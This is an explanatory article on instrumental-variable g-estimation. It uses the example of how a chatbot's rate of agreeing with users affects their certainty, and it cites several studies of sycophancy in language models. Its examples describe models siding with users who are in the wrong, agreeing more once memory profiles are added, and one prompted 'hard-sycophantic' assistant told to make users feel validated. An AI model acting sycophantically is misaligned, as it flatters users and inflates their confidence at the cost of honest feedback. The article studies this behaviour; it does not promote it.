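# Instrumental-variable g-estimation of how much an AI behaviour affects people

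## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Instrumental-variable g-estimation is a statistical method that estimates how much each unit of a treatment changes an outcome. It is used when people who receive more of the treatment differ in unrecorded ways from people who receive less. Epidemiologists developed it for medicines and workplace exposures. In principle it also applies to the behaviour of AI systems, which often varies by degree. For example, the same chatbot may agree with one user in nearly every reply and with another in about half.

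Suppose people use a chatbot for a month, then each rate from 0 to 100 how certain they are that they are right about what they discussed with it. Does a chatbot that agrees with users more often make them more certain, and by how much for each extra ten percentage points in its agreement rate?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives some reason to expect a rise. In that study, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. Sycophantic feedback, meaning examples chosen to fit the person's own guess, made them less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more mixed results with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks. Their ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning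 than if it opposed it. Even so, chatting with it moved participants who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the 29-point gap grew to 59 points and participants converged less. So talking to an AI can bring people's views closer together even though extra agreement in its replies has the opposite effect.

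Neither study gives a figure per unit of agreement over a month. The closest existing design is probably the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal advice. The primary outcomes included intellectual humility and feeling understood by other humans, but not certainty of being right.

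### Dose, outcome and what nobody observes

The dose is the measured amount of an AI behaviour that a user receives, here the share of the month's replies that agree with the user. The outcome is what researchers measure in the person afterwards, here the certainty rating. The word "dose" comes from medicine, but Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for applying it to AI as well. They want epidemiologists to study AI use much as they study air pollution, with attention to intensity and duration. They also note that the analogy is imperfect because a chatbot adapts to each user during a conversation, so two people with the same nominal exposure can have very different experiences.

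Suppose the AI agrees with a user, Maria, in 80 percent of its replies, a dose of 80 percent, and she ends the month at 74 on the certainty scale. Had it agreed in only 50 percent, she would have ended at 68. Both scores are potential outcomes, meaning the certainty she would have at a given dose, whether or not she received that dose. The effect on Maria is the difference between them, 6 points for 30 percentage points of agreement, or 2 points for every 10. The 50 percent dose is the reference dose, the level against which researchers compare all others.

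Only the 74 is observed, and treating it as a potential outcome requires an assumption that Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, call consistency. It means that a person's outcome after the dose they happened to receive is the same as it would have been if someone had set that dose. Consistency is less plausible when one label covers several different treatments. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2019), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, give the example of "starting breastfeeding", which may mean a short attempt or several months. An agreement rate of 80 percent has the same problem, since the AI might be agreeing with Maria's spelling or supporting her in a quarrel with her sister.

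Since nobody observes the 68, we could instead compare Maria with a user who did receive 50 percent. This works if the two are alike in everything else that affects certainty, but they may well not be. A user who states opinions flatly and objects to every correction will tend to draw more agreement from the chatbot, and would probably have finished the month feeling certain anyway. If nobody recorded that assertiveness, it is an unobserved confounder, meaning a trait or circumstance that is missing from the data and affects both the dose and the outcome.

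Ordinary g-estimation avoids this problem by assuming ignorability. This means that among people with the same recorded covariates, such as age and certainty at the start of the month, the dose is unrelated to the outcome each person would have had at the reference dose. In Maria's case, ignorability requires that if users who received 80 percent had received 50 percent instead, they would have ended the month just as certain, on average, as users with the same recorded covariates who did receive 50 percent. The assumption fails because of differences in assertiveness that weren't recorded.

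The instrumental form uses an instrument instead of assuming ignorability. An instrument is a variable that shifts the dose, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the dose. The natural candidate is a coin flip that decides whether a user gets a more or less agreeable version of the AI.

### The causal diagram

The whole argument can be drawn as a diagram with four items: the coin flip, the agreement rate, the user's certainty and the user's assertiveness. Arrows run from the coin flip to the agreement rate, from the agreement rate to certainty, and from assertiveness to both the agreement rate and certainty.

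coin flip → agreement rate → certainty

agreement rate ← assertiveness → certainty

The method depends on the arrows missing from the diagram. No arrow leads directly from the coin flip to certainty, and nothing connects the coin flip with assertiveness. When researchers compare users with high and low agreement rates, the difference in certainty mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of assertiveness. When they compare users by coin flip instead, both groups have the same share of assertive people, apart from chance, and any difference in average certainty must have come through the agreement rate.

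Hernán and Robins (2006), in *Instruments for Causal Inference*, draw this same diagram for a double-blind drug trial, with random assignment in place of the coin flip and the drug a patient actually takes in place of the agreement rate. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, draw one for conversations with an AI. They imagine researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll inflames it, so the two receive very different amounts of rudeness. Their diagram also has a complication that the drug trial lacks, because the features of a conversation that researchers measure and those they don't can both affect the outcome. This opens a path from the coin flip to certainty that bypasses the agreement rate.

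### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks what an agreeable AI does to its users could mean any of three things, and the answers can be different numbers.

A company about to release a new version may only want to know what that version does on average, whatever agreement rate each user ends up with. This is the assignment effect, also called the intention-to-treat effect. Randomisation is enough to estimate it. The company can give the new version to a random half of its users and compare average certainty between the two groups. Conlon and Schwardmann make this kind of comparison. But an assignment effect applies only to the two versions compared. Suppose every ten points of agreement adds 2 points of certainty for everybody. A version that raises the average agreement rate by ten points then has an assignment effect of 2, and a version that raises it by thirty has an effect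 of 6, although users respond to agreement in the same way in both cases. The effects differ because of the first stage, which is the amount by which the instrument shifts the average dose.

Someone deciding how agreeable a model ought to be needs the effect of each unit of the behaviour. A structural mean model is a way to write that effect down. It covers the people who received a given dose and describes how their mean outcome would change if they had received the reference dose instead. The formula inside it is the blip function, and the simplest one for this case is

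effect = ψ × (dose − 50) / 10,

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the number of certainty points per ten percentage points of agreement. With ψ = 2, the effect of a dose of 80 is 6, as it was for Maria. G-estimation is the search for the ψ that, once researchers subtract the implied effect from everyone's outcome, leaves the outcomes unrelated to the dose or, in the instrumental form, to the instrument.

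Finally, a regulator might want to know what would happen if every user received the same set dose. This differs from the per-unit question. Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that a structural mean model with more than two doses is not simply a dose-response curve, because its values at different doses concern different people. Suppose half the users gain 3 points of certainty per ten percentage points of agreement and receive 80 percent agreement, while the other half gain 1 point per ten and receive 60 percent. Relative to a dose of 50 percent, the effect is 1 point among people who received 60 and 9 points among people who received 80. Joining those values into a curve would suggest that agreement has little effect up to 60 percent and a much larger effect above it, even though each user's response is a straight line. Compared with giving everyone 50 percent, giving everyone 60 percent would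 add 2 points on average, and giving everyone 80 percent would add 6.

Fresh and Shin draw finer distinctions, separating the effect of assignment from the effects of a conversational policy, of a feature such as civility, and of cumulative exposure to that feature, which they call dosage. A month's agreement rate is a dosage in their sense. Which effect matters depends on what the person asking can control, as Goetghebeur and colleagues show with a programme to encourage breastfeeding. A health authority can only decide whether to offer the programme, while a mother decides whether to join, start breastfeeding and continue for three months. Each of those steps has its own effect on the baby's weight.

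### Where the method comes from

James Robins, a physician who took up statistics, developed g-estimation for treatments that change over time in response to the patient's condition, which is a harder problem than a single dose. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest to workers' compensation cases in which he testified, where the question was often whether chemicals at work had probably caused a death or an illness. Workers who fall ill may leave their jobs and avoid further exposure, so past exposure affects health, which in turn affects later exposure. Standard analyses of such data could find a harmful effect where none existed.

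Robins published a general solution in 1986. The "g" refers to generalised treatment regimes, which are rules that may adjust a person's treatment as their condition changes. His first method for estimating the effects of these regimes had a serious flaw. With the usual statistical models, it would reject the hypothesis of no effect in a large enough study, even when the hypothesis was true. He introduced structural nested models in 1989 to fix this, and g-estimation is the method for fitting them. The structural mean model above is the version for a dose at a single time.

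Patients don't always fill their prescriptions, so the dose a patient takes can differ from the treatment a doctor prescribes. Robins noted in 1989 and again in 1993 that the prescribed treatment can serve as an instrument for the dose taken, provided that the outcome depends on the prescription only through that dose. In a randomised trial, the assigned treatment is the instrument, and the method corrects for non-compliance. Fresh and Shin propose applying the idea to AI, with the assigned version as the prescription and the actual conversation showing how far the user "complied". "Complied" is a little awkward here, because a chatbot that gives in to a stubborn user has departed from the prescription as much as the user has.

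### What an instrument must satisfy, and what that buys

Hernán and Robins state three conditions. The instrument must affect the dose. It must affect the outcome only through the dose, which is the exclusion restriction. And it must share no causes with the outcome. (They also allow a looser version of the condition on the dose, in which the instrument and the dose merely have a common cause.)

Researchers can check that the coin flip affects the dose by comparing agreement rates between the two groups. Randomisation rules out shared causes, since nothing about a user influences how the coin lands. The exclusion restriction is harder to satisfy than in a double-blind drug trial, where patients on the drug and on the placebo have the same experience apart from the drug itself. Chatbot users may not know which version they have, but they read everything it writes, and versions seldom differ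 in agreement alone. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) prints the instructions for a "hard-sycophantic" assistant, which is told to agree with the user's claims and back down under pushback, but also given the primary goal to "make the user feel confident, validated and affirmed". If reassurance raises certainty on its own, the coin flip affects the outcome by a second route, and an analysis that counts only agreement will attribute both effects to agreement.

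Data alone will not settle whether this has happened. Hernán and Robins stress that neither the exclusion restriction nor the absence of shared causes can be verified empirically. For some treatments with only a few levels, the data can reveal that an instrument is invalid. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) shows that this partial check is unavailable when the treatment is continuous, unless researchers restrict the form of the model. An agreement rate is practically continuous, so the same limit applies to it.

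Even if all three conditions hold, they give only bounds on the average effect, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data. Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, analyse a trial of 40,373 women with extremely dense breast tissue, some of whom were invited to have extra MRI scans, and compare their rates of breast cancer. Of the invited women, 41 percent never had the scan. Among women who would accept an invitation, the scans lowered the cancer rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. For all women, the bounds run from a reduction of 0.45 points to an increase of 40.2. The upper bound is absurdly high because nobody knows what the scan would have done for the women who did not take up the invitation, so it allows for practically all of them developing cancer if scanned.

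That is the easier case, where people either get the treatment or don't. For a continuous dose, Kilbertus, Kusner and Silva (2020) point out in *A Class of Algorithms for General Instrumental Variable Models* that the bounds rule out nothing without further restrictions. Fairly weak restrictions can make the bounds useful again, for instance assuming that dose and outcome respond to their causes with only a finite number of sudden jumps.

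Estimating a single number for the effect, rather than a range, requires a fourth assumption. According to *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024), most candidates for it either limit how much effects differ between people or require that the instrument never move anyone's dose in the wrong direction. Researchers seem to prefer making such an assumption to reporting a range, or bounds. Locher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 instrumental-variable studies in leading journals, none of which used bounds.

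The fourth assumption also determines which effect can be estimated. For a yes-or-no treatment, one option is to assume that the effect among people who took it is the same in both arms of the trial. According to Locher and colleagues, this gives an exact figure for those people but leaves the average effect over everyone undetermined. For the chatbot, the corresponding assumption can give the effect of agreement on users at the doses they actually received, but not the effect of a month in which every user gets 80 percent, which is what the regulator wants to know.

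## Why the dose a user receives is confounded

A company can randomly assign users a more agreeable chatbot, but the dose each user receives, the rate at which the chatbot agrees with them, also depends on what they write. Two users of the same version can therefore receive very different doses over a month, and whatever made them write differently may also affect how certain they are.

### The user writes half of the conversation

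In Fresh and Shin's example, the therapist and the troll take part in a study of civility in political conversation. The rude chatbot opens both conversations in the same way, but its replies to the therapist soften much as a person's would, while the troll answers the opening with an insult. Someone scoring the transcripts for incivility would give the therapist's a low score and the troll's a very high one. The researchers then ask both people what they think of democratic institutions. The two probably held different views on that beforehand, so incivility and the final answers could be related even if incivility had no effect on anyone.

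The confounding runs along a chain:

user's traits → user's messages → conversation so far → AI's next message

The same traits also affect the outcome directly. Random assignment of the version leaves this chain intact.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this confounding can bias an estimate. Suppose every ten percentage points of agreement raise every user's certainty by 2 points. Half the users are assertive, like Maria, and would end the month at 68 if the AI agreed with them in 50 percent of its replies. The other half would end at 56 with the same rate of agreement. Both versions of the AI agree with assertive users 20 percentage points more often than with the others.

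| Version | Users | Agreement rate | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | Assertive | 80% | 74 |
| More agreeable | Not assertive | 60% | 58 |
| Less agreeable | Assertive | 60% | 70 |
| Less agreeable | Not assertive | 40% | 54 |

Within the more agreeable version, users who received 20 more points of agreement were 16 points more certain. That is 8 points of certainty per ten points of agreement, four times the true effect. A straight line fitted through all four groups gives 5 points per ten, which is still far too high. The two middle groups received the same dose but differ by 12 points of certainty, entirely because of assertiveness.

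### How much users move the dose

The 20-point gap is made up, but the way a person writes does change how much a model agrees. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model reworded each question in ten ways, as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") or convictions ("I am convinced that..."). Each version affirmed or denied the claim, and the beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user". Three models answered each of the 440 prompts, including the original questions, ten times, and two of the three graded every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

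Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Rewording them as plain statements, beliefs or convictions gave scores 24 percentage points higher. Plain statements scored lowest of the three, beliefs a good deal higher, and convictions slightly higher than beliefs. This confounds studies of certainty, because users who write "I am convinced" presumably tend to end the month more certain whatever the AI does.

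These effect sizes may not carry over to real chats. The prompts were synthetic single messages, and the median score across all replies was only 1 out of 15. GPT-4o was also much more sycophantic than the two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wording affects sycophancy on factual questions with known answers as well as on debatable ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests such factual questions with the user's opinion worded in 21 ways. Presenting the opinion as one the model shares ("we think") increased sycophancy most.

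People seem to settle into habits of wording, so the differences between them don't average out over a month as they largely would if each person's wording varied from day to day. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people's ways of writing to a model form early and stabilise quickly.

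A user's past also affects the dose through personalisation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, and each student sent between 14 and 277 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's chat history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong.

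| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile is a short summary of the user that a model writes from past conversations. For three of the five models, the profile raised agreement far more than the conversations themselves did.

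It's less clear that these increases depend on who the user is. The researchers found no significant link with students' gender or politics, or with how well the model had inferred their personality, though a sample of 38 students could have missed moderate differences between kinds of people. Synthetic conversations that contained nothing about any user also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead author, Shomik Jain, suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. But users also influence length. If longer histories bring more agreement, heavy users get a higher dose than light users, and heavy use could easily be correlated with attachment to the chatbot.

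In the same study, mirroring in political explanations depended more clearly on the user. Access to the history made no significant difference by itself, but explanations moved closer to a student's own views when the model had inferred those views accurately, so students who revealed their politics got more mirroring.

### Users also choose the model and its settings

Outside an experiment, people choose which AI to use. Without any history, GPT 4.1 Mini sided with the person in the wrong in 73 percent of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30 percent, so this choice alone can change the dose substantially. People who like agreement may also seek it out. In Cheng (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

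Reply length is confounded in the same way. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who prefers concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries favourably. Anyone comparing ratings by reply length would mistake the reader's existing preference for an effect of short replies.

A user's settings can confound the dose even when the version is assigned at random. A user who turns memory off, or gives the AI a standing instruction to be blunt, changes the dose for reasons that may also affect the outcome.

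### When the logs hold everything the model received

There is a good argument that methods without an instrument can also work, based on a difference between a chatbot and a doctor. A doctor choosing a treatment may notice that a patient looks frail and never write it down. A language model receives text and settings. From these it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), draws one at random and repeats until the reply is complete. Jin and Syrgkanis base their analysis on this property of "stateless" systems, whose output depends on the input and internal randomness rather than on who is asking.

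So Maria's assertiveness can affect the next reply only through the words she has typed and the settings she has chosen. If the log contains all of these inputs, ignorability holds for that reply, because an assertive user and a timid one with identical inputs have the same chance of getting agreement, and whether each gets it depends only on the random draw.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states the general assumption for logged decisions, which is that the action depends only on the recorded context and on randomness unrelated to anything else. In medicine, researchers have to hope that clinicians recorded everything they used. The operator of a language model can make the assumption true by saving the input. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats the probability of each action in each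 context as known, so the assumption holds by construction.

Fresh and Shin are more pessimistic, arguing that users with the same conversation history can still differ in traits that affect both the next message and the outcome, because the history may not fully capture them. This worry seems too strong for an AI. In their own set-up, the AI's message is a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the history and the version, so two users who share both have the same chance of each reply, whatever their personalities. The log therefore needs to contain everything the model received, but it doesn't need to capture Maria's character. The worry is fair for a human conversation partner, who may see a face or hear a tone of voice that no transcript records.

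Identical inputs are rare, since almost every conversation is unique. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to estimate effects without them. They treat each reply as a "micro experiment" on a single person, who saw one reply and could have seen another. The researcher reruns the model on the same input and records what the alternative reply would have been like.

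If 1,000 assertive users send messages that draw agreement 90 percent of the time, and 1,000 other users send messages that draw it 50 percent of the time, about 900 assertive and 500 other users see an agreeing reply, while 100 assertive and 500 other users see a disagreeing one. Comparing users who saw agreement with users who saw disagreement therefore mixes the effect of agreement with that of assertiveness. To separate the two, a researcher can run the model a second time for every user and keep only the users for whom one reply agrees and the other disagrees.

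| | Saw agreement, alternative disagreed | Saw disagreement, alternative agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive users | 90 | 90 |
| Other users | 250 | 250 |

The two columns contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences, so a difference in their average outcomes is an effect of the replies. The comparison doesn't require knowing which users were assertive.

The second run must use the same model version, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are). Messages to which the model would always respond in the same way add no information to the estimate. The method estimates the effect of an agreeing reply as that model writes it, including any extra warmth that comes with the agreement.

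Ordinary g-estimation can use these re-runs too. It needs the average dose that someone with a given history would receive, and the re-runs provide an estimate of that average.

### Where the records fall short

The argument depends on a complete record, which many researchers won't have. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that if past decisions depended on information that nobody saved, comparisons remain confounded even between cases with the same recorded context. A researcher who collects transcripts from users may lack the operator's standing instructions to the model and the documents it retrieved. Users may also withhold parts of their chats. Jain and colleagues let participants remove exchanges from the study data, and six of them removed a total of 14 queries out of more than 3,000. Researchers studying more sensitive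 topics should probably expect more removals.

Memory is a harder problem for outside researchers because commercial chatbots don't expose their memory profiles through the programming interface. Jain and colleagues had to build their own. It is also unclear how these products extract details from past chats and feed them back to the model. Two users might have identical transcripts today while one has a stored note that she dislikes being corrected. The note would make the model more likely to agree with her, and her dislike of correction might also affect how certain she is. Given how much memory profiles raised agreement in three of the five models, leaving such notes out of the record is a serious omission.

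Even a complete log can be too complex to use directly. The average history in the two-week study ran to 34,416 tokens. An analyst who can't re-run the model has to adjust for the text itself, in practice by reducing it to a summary such as topic and tone. Fresh and Shin show that confounding returns unless the summary captures everything in the history that affects both the next message and the outcome. For instance, a summary that omits how often a user has rejected corrections would probably leave some confounding.

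Re-running the model avoids relying on the summary, but it requires access to the version that wrote the original replies. Athey and colleagues note that providers keep many, but not all, old versions available for a time. They also warn about estimating probabilities from a few samples, because some analyses weight each person by one divided by the estimated probability, and those weights are too large on average even when the probability estimates are unbiased.

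The most serious difficulty in the chatbot example is that the dose is an agreement rate measured over a month of replies. Suppose Maria and another user send the same opening message and both get a reply that disagrees. Maria objects, and the chatbot backs down. The other user accepts the correction. Maria now has the higher agreement rate, although both users started with the same message. Adjusting only for the opening message leaves the comparison confounded by assertiveness. Adjusting for the whole transcript doesn't work either, because users with the same transcript have the same agreement rate, so there is no difference in dose to compare.

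Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to single-round exchanges because, once users respond and the model answers again, the output generally depends on the user's unrecorded traits, even after adjusting for the starting context. Re-running the model produces another possible reply, but it doesn't show what Maria would have written back to it.

### Choosing between full logs and an instrument

Ordinary g-estimation on full logs would be enough for a company that saves every input, including memory and standing instructions, and wants to estimate the effect of a single reply, such as whether an agreeing reply makes users more likely to submit a wrong answer in the next minute. The company could also study a whole month by treating each reply as a separate dose with its own recorded history, but that analysis must account for how each reply changes what the user writes next.

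Researchers need an instrument when an unobserved confounder remains. One usually remains for someone outside the company who has transcripts but can't see the product's memory. One also remains when people chose their own model for unrecorded reasons, or when the data contain only a month's total and not the sequence of replies behind it.

Using an instrument requires the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the version affects people only through agreement. The full-log analysis doesn't need this assumption, so a company that already has complete logs and a question about single replies may be better off without an instrument.

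## How g-estimation works, with and without an instrument

G-estimation starts with a guess at ψ and subtracts the guessed effect from everyone's outcome. The two forms of the method differ only in whether they then compare what remains with the dose or with the instrument, but their estimates can differ greatly when there is an unobserved confounder.

### The model and the subtraction

Write A for the dose, Y for the outcome, L for the recorded covariates and Z for the instrument. Y⁰ is the potential outcome at the reference dose. It is convenient to write the agreement rate as a fraction, so that 80 percent is 0.80, and to use zero agreement as the reference. The linear structural mean model is then

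E(Y | A, L, Z) − E(Y⁰ | A, L, Z) = ψA,

where E(Y | A, L, Z) is the average outcome among people with a given dose, covariates and instrument value. The right-hand side is the blip function. On this scale, ψ is the number of certainty points that separate complete agreement from none, so a ψ of 10 means 1 point for every ten percentage points.

With a linear blip function, the choice of reference dose doesn't affect ψ. Zero agreement is an odd reference, since hardly any chatbot disagrees every time, but moving it to 50 percent would change the subtracted amount by the same constant for everyone, so comparisons between groups would stay the same.

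For any candidate ψ, define

H(ψ) = Y − ψA.

H(ψ) is the outcome with the supposed effect of the dose removed. The model implies that, at the true ψ, H(ψ) and Y⁰ have the same average among people with a given dose, covariates and instrument value. We can calculate H(ψ) for any candidate ψ, even though we can't observe Y⁰.

The equality holds on average but not necessarily for each individual. Suppose two users both received a dose of 0.80, and going from no agreement to complete agreement would add 5 points to the first user's certainty and 15 to the second's. For this pair ψ is the average effect, 10, so the researcher subtracts 8 points from each user's certainty. The correct amounts are 4 and 12, but these also average 8, and the method needs only the average to be right. Vansteelandt and Joffe also describe a stricter model in which the subtraction recovers each person's own potential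 outcome. They consider it seldom plausible, because it requires everyone with the same outcome, dose and covariates to respond identically.

### Estimation under ignorability

Under ignorability, the average of Y⁰ is the same at every dose within each covariate group, so at the true ψ the same must hold for H(ψ). To find a ψ with this property, take A − E(A | L), the amount by which a user's dose exceeds the average for people with the same covariates. If H(ψ) is unrelated to the dose, multiplying the two and adding up over all users should give zero, apart from chance:

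Σ [A − E(A | L)] × (Y − ψA) = 0.

This is the estimating equation, and its solution is

ψ = Σ [A − E(A | L)] Y / Σ [A − E(A | L)] A.

Without covariates, the solution is just the slope of an ordinary least-squares line of outcome on dose.

A researcher can also find ψ by trial and error, which is closer to the idea behind the method. Hernán and Robins do this in their textbook with data on quitting smoking and weight gain. *G-Estimation of Structural Nested Models*, an online companion with code for the example, computes H for a given ψ and adds it to a model that predicts quitting from the measured confounders. The best ψ is the one at which H no longer helps to predict quitting. In this example it is 3.446, meaning that quitting leads to a gain of about 3.4 kilograms.

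Now take a made-up population in which ignorability fails. It has four equally large groups. Z is 1 for users with the more agreeable version and 0 for the others, while U is 1 for assertive users and 0 for everyone else. Nobody recorded U. The dose and outcome are

A = 0.40 + 0.20Z + 0.20U

Y = 40 + 10A + 20U.

The true ψ is 10. Assertive users get more agreement from either version and are 20 points more certain at any given dose.

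| Version | Users | A | Y | H(10) | H(60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreeable | Not assertive | 0.40 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| Less agreeable | Assertive | 0.60 | 66 | 60 | 30 |
| More agreeable | Not assertive | 0.60 | 46 | 40 | 10 |
| More agreeable | Assertive | 0.80 | 68 | 60 | 20 |

The average dose is 0.60, so the two middle groups have A − E(A) = 0 and drop out of the estimating equation. The remaining groups, the first and last, differ by 24 points of certainty and 0.40 of dose. The estimate is 24 / 0.40 = 60, six times the true effect, because 20 of the 24 points come from assertiveness.

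The wrong answer also passes the check perfectly, because H(60) averages 20 at each of the doses 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. H(10), which uses the true effect, fails because its average rises from 40 to 50 to 60 across those doses. A researcher who assumed ignorability could not detect the error from the doses and outcomes alone.

### Estimation with an instrument

Comparing the two versions reveals the error. H(60) averages 25 among users of the less agreeable version and 15 among users of the more agreeable one. If 60 were the true effect, these would be the two groups' average certainty at the reference dose. A coin flip decided who got which version, so those averages should be equal, and 60 must be wrong. H(10) averages 50 in both groups, so an effect of 10 is consistent with the random assignment.

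With any valid instrument, people with the same covariates have the same average Y⁰ at every value of the instrument, and at the true ψ the same goes for H(ψ). Vansteelandt and Didelez (2015), in *Robustness and efficiency of covariate adjusted linear instrumental variable estimators*, set out the resulting estimating equation in a general form. The simplest version is

Σ [Z − E(Z | L)] × (Y − ψA) = 0.

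This equation differs from the one under ignorability only in that Z replaces A in the square brackets. A user's weight now depends on which version they were assigned instead of how much agreement they drew from it, so assertiveness doesn't influence the weights.

With two versions and no covariates, the equation requires H(ψ) to have the same average in both groups. Writing Y₁ and A₁ for the average outcome and dose with the more agreeable version, and Y₀ and A₀ for the averages with the less agreeable one (so that Y₀ here is an ordinary average, not the potential outcome Y⁰), this means

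Y₁ − ψA₁ = Y₀ − ψA₀,

and therefore

ψ = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (A₁ − A₀).

In the example, average certainty is 57 with the more agreeable version and 55 with the other, and the average doses are 0.70 and 0.50. The estimate is the assignment effect (57 − 55 = 2) divided by the first stage (0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20), which is 10.

The fourth assumption, which a single estimate needs on top of the three instrument conditions, is easy to miss here because it consists of something absent from the blip function. The effect is ψA whichever version a person was assigned, with no Z in it. Statisticians call this no effect modification by the instrument. To see why the method needs it, let the effect be ψ₀ among users of the less agreeable version and ψ₁ among users of the other. The condition becomes

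55 − 0.50ψ₀ = 57 − 0.70ψ₁.

Setting ψ₀ and ψ₁ both to 10 solves this, but so does ψ₀ = −4 with ψ₁ = 0. The same averages could therefore come from a population in which agreement makes one group less certain and has no effect on the other.

The assumption is weaker than assuming that everyone responds identically. As Hernán and Robins explain, it can still fail if the unobserved confounder also changes the size of the effect. In the example, the users who received a dose of 0.60 are all assertive if they had the less agreeable version, and none are assertive if they had the more agreeable one. If agreement sways assertive people less, the effect of that dose differs between versions.

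### Two-stage least squares

Most researchers with an instrument use two-stage least squares. In the first stage, they fit a line that predicts the dose from the instrument. In the example, the predicted dose is 0.50 for everyone with the less agreeable version and 0.70 for everyone with the more agreeable one. In the second stage, they fit a line that predicts the outcome from the predicted dose. Certainty rises by 2 points as the predicted dose rises by 0.20, so the slope is again 10.

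Sjolander and Martinussen (2019), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation with the R Package ivtools*, describe the first stage as extracting the variation in the dose that is unrelated to the confounders. Maria's predicted dose depends only on her version, so it leaves out the part of her actual dose that reflects her assertiveness.

Vansteelandt and Joffe describe two-stage least squares as a special case of g-estimation. With a linear effect and a single coin flip, neither method has a practical advantage. G-estimation is more useful when the outcome is yes-or-no, where two-stage methods are generally biased, or when the chance of getting each version depends on covariates.

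Vansteelandt and Didelez show that two-stage least squares remains consistent even when its first-stage linear model, which describes how the dose depends on the instrument and covariates, is wrong, provided that the linear model for how the covariates affect the outcome is right. Consistent means that the estimate approaches the true ψ as the sample grows. More elaborate two-stage methods can lose this protection, so an analyst who replaces the first-stage line with a curve, perhaps because the dose can't go above 1, may get a less reliable estimate.

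### Covariates and double robustness

Sometimes the chance of getting the more agreeable version differs between users. Suppose half of a company's users pay for a subscription, and the company gives that version to 75 percent of paying users but only 25 percent of free users. Paying users are 8 points more certain than free users at any given dose. Average doses are still 0.50 and 0.70, whether or not people pay. Average certainty is as follows.

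| Users | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 55 | 57 |
| Paying | 63 | 65 |
| All | 57 | 63 |

The simple ratio is now 6 / 0.20 = 30, three times the true effect, because people with the more agreeable version are more often paying users. Subscription status affects both the instrument and the outcome, so the instrument is valid only among people with the same status.

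The term Z − E(Z | L) fixes this. Among 400 paying users, the 300 with the more agreeable version get a weight of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 each and the other 100 get −0.75 each, for totals of 75 and −75. Among 400 free users, the 100 with the more agreeable version get 0.75 each and the other 300 get −0.25 each, so the totals are again 75 and −75. The estimating equation therefore compares users only within each group. The difference is 2 points in both groups, and the estimate returns to 10.

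This requires a correct model of how the chance of each version depends on the covariates. Okui, Small and colleagues (2012), in *Doubly Robust Instrumental Variable Regression*, developed estimators that offer a second chance if that model is wrong. The equation gains one more term,

Σ [Z − E(Z | L)] × [Y − ψA − m(L)] = 0,

where m(L) is a model of the average outcome at the reference dose among people with covariates L. The estimate is consistent if either the model for the instrument or m(L) is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. The blip function still has to be right in both cases.

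The correct m(L) in the example is 50 for free users and 58 for paying users. An analyst could get it wrong by using one value for everybody, or get the instrument wrong by supposing that everyone had a 50 percent chance of each version. The estimates of ψ are then:

| | Correct m(L) | Same m(L) for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chances (25% and 75%) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong chances (50% for everyone) | 10 | 30 |

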